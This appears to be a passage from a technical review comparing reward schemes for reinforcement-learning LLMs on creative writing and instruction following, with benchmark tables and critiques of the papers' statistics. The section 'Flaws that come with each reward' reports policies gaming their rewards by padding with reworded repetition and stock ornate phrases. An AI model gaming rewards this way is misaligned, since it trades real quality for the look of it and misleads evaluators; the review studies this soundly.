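| RLMR without filtering | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

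Training on the writing reward alone improved the writing but made the policy worse at following instructions. Its answers grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average, which makes word limits hard to meet. Training on the check alone raised the ComplexBench score by nine points but lowered the other three scores.

RLMR beat the average of the two rewards on all four tests, but some of that lead comes from a filter that drops uninformative groups of rollouts. If the averaging run had no such filter, the fair comparison is with RLMR without the filter, in the second-to-last row. In that comparison, the penalty adds only 0.21 to the WritingBench score but about three to four points on the instruction-following tests, where a penalty for breaking rules ought to help. Three other starting models also did better with RLMR than with averaging, except that a small Llama model scored slightly lower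 on ComplexBench.

Human raters compared texts for 200 of the WriteEval prompts. RLMR won 45.5% of the comparisons against the writing reward alone and 33.5% against the average; the rest were ties or losses. Liao and colleagues report a win rate of 72.75% in the abstract but don't explain it. It equals 45.5% plus half of the remaining 54.5%, which would be right only if all of the remaining comparisons were ties.

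### Comparing drafts one criterion at a time

Most qualities of a story can't be checked as definitely as a constraint can, so Shen and colleagues have a judge compare every pair of rollouts separately on each criterion. With eight rollouts and four criteria, this takes 112 judge calls and produces a table of each rollout's win rate on each criterion.

In one example, a user wants a poem about a girl who doesn't give him butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings won't. A language model wrote the criteria and rated the importance of each from 1 to 3. It gave a 3 to being an original poem and to expressing the contrast between butterflies and lasting feelings, and a 2 to poetic craft and to an affectionate tone.

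The algorithm adjusts these weights for every group. A criterion gains weight if it separates the rollouts clearly, and loses weight if its win rates closely follow those of another criterion, since the two may measure the same quality. For the poems, the weights changed little, from 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.29, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.20.

The last step imagines an ideal poem with the best result that any of the eight achieved on each criterion, and a worst poem with the worst results. If *D*⁺ is a poem's distance from the ideal and *D*⁻ its distance from the worst, its reward is

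$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-}$$

The best of the eight has distances of 0.013 and 0.232, which gives a reward of 0.95. The weakest gets 0.07.

Shen and colleagues object to weighted averages because a strength on one criterion can cancel a weakness on another. Their own distance formula allows this too. One of the eight poems had the lowest win rate for craft, 14%, but a win rate of 64% for expressing the contrast. Another poem's win rates were all between 36% and 43%. A weighted average ranks the second poem slightly higher, while the distance formula ranks the first higher, by 0.42 to 0.36.

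Comparison is also an odd way to check a simple requirement. All eight texts were poems, but their win rates on the criterion that asked for an original poem ranged from 29% to 89%. The judge may have found differences in originality, but it might also have relied on differences that didn't matter.

The next table separates several parts of the method. In each case the team trained Qwen3-8B with the same judge.

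| How the judge's verdicts become a reward | WritingBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Each rollout scored alone, distance formula | 61.81 | 57.86 |
| Pairs compared on each criterion, weighted average | 62.45 | 59.83 |
| Pairs compared overall, with the criteria in view | 63.00 | 61.79 |
| Pairs compared on all criteria in one call, distance formula | 63.47 | 62.23 |
| Pairs compared on each criterion, distance formula | 63.66 | 63.02 |

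Switching from separate scores to comparisons, with the formula unchanged, raised the average by 5.16 points. Most of that came from a 13-point gain on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat requests. The gain on WritingBench was 1.85 points.

In the third row, the judge considers all the criteria together and picks one winner. This method used 28 calls per group and did better than taking a weighted average of separate verdicts on each criterion. Separate verdicts did better only with the distance formula, and their lead was less than half a point when the judge also used 28 calls. For writing, it therefore seems to make little difference whether the judge or a formula weighs the criteria. Even this small lead could be due to chance or the judge's bias, because the results come from single training runs, the judge also scored the benchmarks, and no human readers took part.

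### Letting the judge weigh the criteria

Wei and colleagues also let the judge decide how to weigh literary qualities. A critic model gives the judge five criteria for each prompt. For a wedding blessing, the critic chose emotional resonance, originality, conciseness, cultural appropriateness and beauty of language. A frightening story might instead call for atmosphere and a plot twist.

With this approach, the developer doesn't have to decide how to weight originality against conciseness. But the critic's standard of quality can introduce its own bias. For the blessing, the critic reserved top marks in beauty of language for "poetic and refined" phrasing, which could encourage the ornate prose that Heilig found GPT overrates.

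Structure and length are enforced by separate penalties, not by the judge. A rollout gets 2 points for beating another from its group and −2 for losing. It loses 5 points if it writes a plan for a short text or fails to write one for a long text, and up to 5 more for being the wrong length. The structure penalty is large enough that a winner with the wrong structure gets at most −3, which is less than the −2 for a loser with the right structure and length. Shen and colleagues similarly add a full point for a valid format to a quality reward that can't exceed 1.

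A penalty of this size still didn't guarantee compliance. In a separate test of whether models could identify requests that needed a plan, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.5% to 91.4%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 56.8%, although its writing scores improved.

Summing the rewards also makes progress harder to measure. Wins and losses within a group roughly cancel, so the total rises mainly because the policy incurs fewer penalties. Wei and colleagues nevertheless treat this rise as their strongest evidence that the training works. The increase in the largest model's WritingBench score, from 77.11 to 82.42, is better evidence. No experiment separates the effect of the prompt-specific criteria from that of the penalties.

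### What a gate costs on hard prompts

An all-or-nothing gate gives GRPO no learning signal when every text in a group fails, which happens more often on harder prompts. If a policy meets each of five independent requirements 90% of the time, all the texts in a group of eight will fail in fewer than one group in a thousand. If it meets each requirement half the time, only 3% of texts pass, and all eight fail in 78% of groups.

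RLMR's formula doesn't work in that case, because *n* − *k* is zero. The algorithm drops the group and draws another prompt, so training shifts towards requests that the policy can already satisfy. With a weighted sum, the policy would still learn from the group's writing rewards, but this would reinforce the best-written of eight failed responses. A developer could also give partial credit in these groups only.

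The RLMR results don't show obvious damage from dropping groups. With the filter on, the score on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in each prompt, rose from 77.83% to 79.04%. But the filter also removes groups with uniformly high or low rewards, and the benefit of removing those could hide some harm from losing hard prompts.

Mistakes in the check add to the problem. If the checker judges each requirement correctly 95% of the time, a text that meets all five passes only 77% of the time. Training then treats nearly a quarter of the texts that obeyed the prompt as below average. Requirements that a program can check avoid these mistakes.

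### Flaws that come with each reward

Wu and colleagues list the tricks their policy learned, most of which trace back to a particular reward. The length reward led it to fill space with slightly altered copies of earlier passages. The format reward penalised repetition, but the changes in wording made the repetition harder to detect. The writing reward favoured sophisticated-sounding words and certain stock openings, such as "Early morning", so the policy used them where they added nothing.

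An added reward can also remove a flaw. In the RLMR experiment, the constraint check stopped the growth in length that the writing reward had encouraged. Whether the combination is safer than its parts depends partly on how the rewards are combined. In a sum, text that exploits a flaw in one reward gets a higher total even if the other rewards stay the same. With a gate, it benefits only if it also passes the check. This protects against padding when the prompt sets a word limit, but not against ornate nonsense that stays within the limit.

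### Who sets the weights

In all of these systems, someone chooses how much each reward counts relative to the others, even where no weight appears. Wu and colleagues gave length, writing and format a weight of one third each. Wei and colleagues penalized a structural mistake by more than the whole difference in reward between winning and losing. Shen and colleagues took their starting weights from a language model, and using those weights without adjustment lowered the average score from 63.02 to 60.24.

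An example from Liao and colleagues suggests that a text can be useful even if it meets only some of its requirements, although they justify their all-or-nothing check by arguing that such a text is as useless as one that meets none. In the example, a doctor wants to answer a patient's thank-you letter, and the reply must begin and end with specified sentences. The policy trained on the writing reward alone produced a warm letter that lacked the opening sentence and got 3 points. The policy trained on the average of the two rewards included both sentences in an otherwise formulaic letter, which got 2.

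A developer could set the preference weight by asking users to choose between pairs of texts in which the better-written one breaks a requirement. In the opening example, if users prefer draft B to draft A, the weight must be below 0.77, and if they also prefer A to C, it must be above 0.67. The pairs would have to cover different kinds of request, since a reader may forgive an extra line in a limerick but not a eulogy that leaves out the dead person's name.
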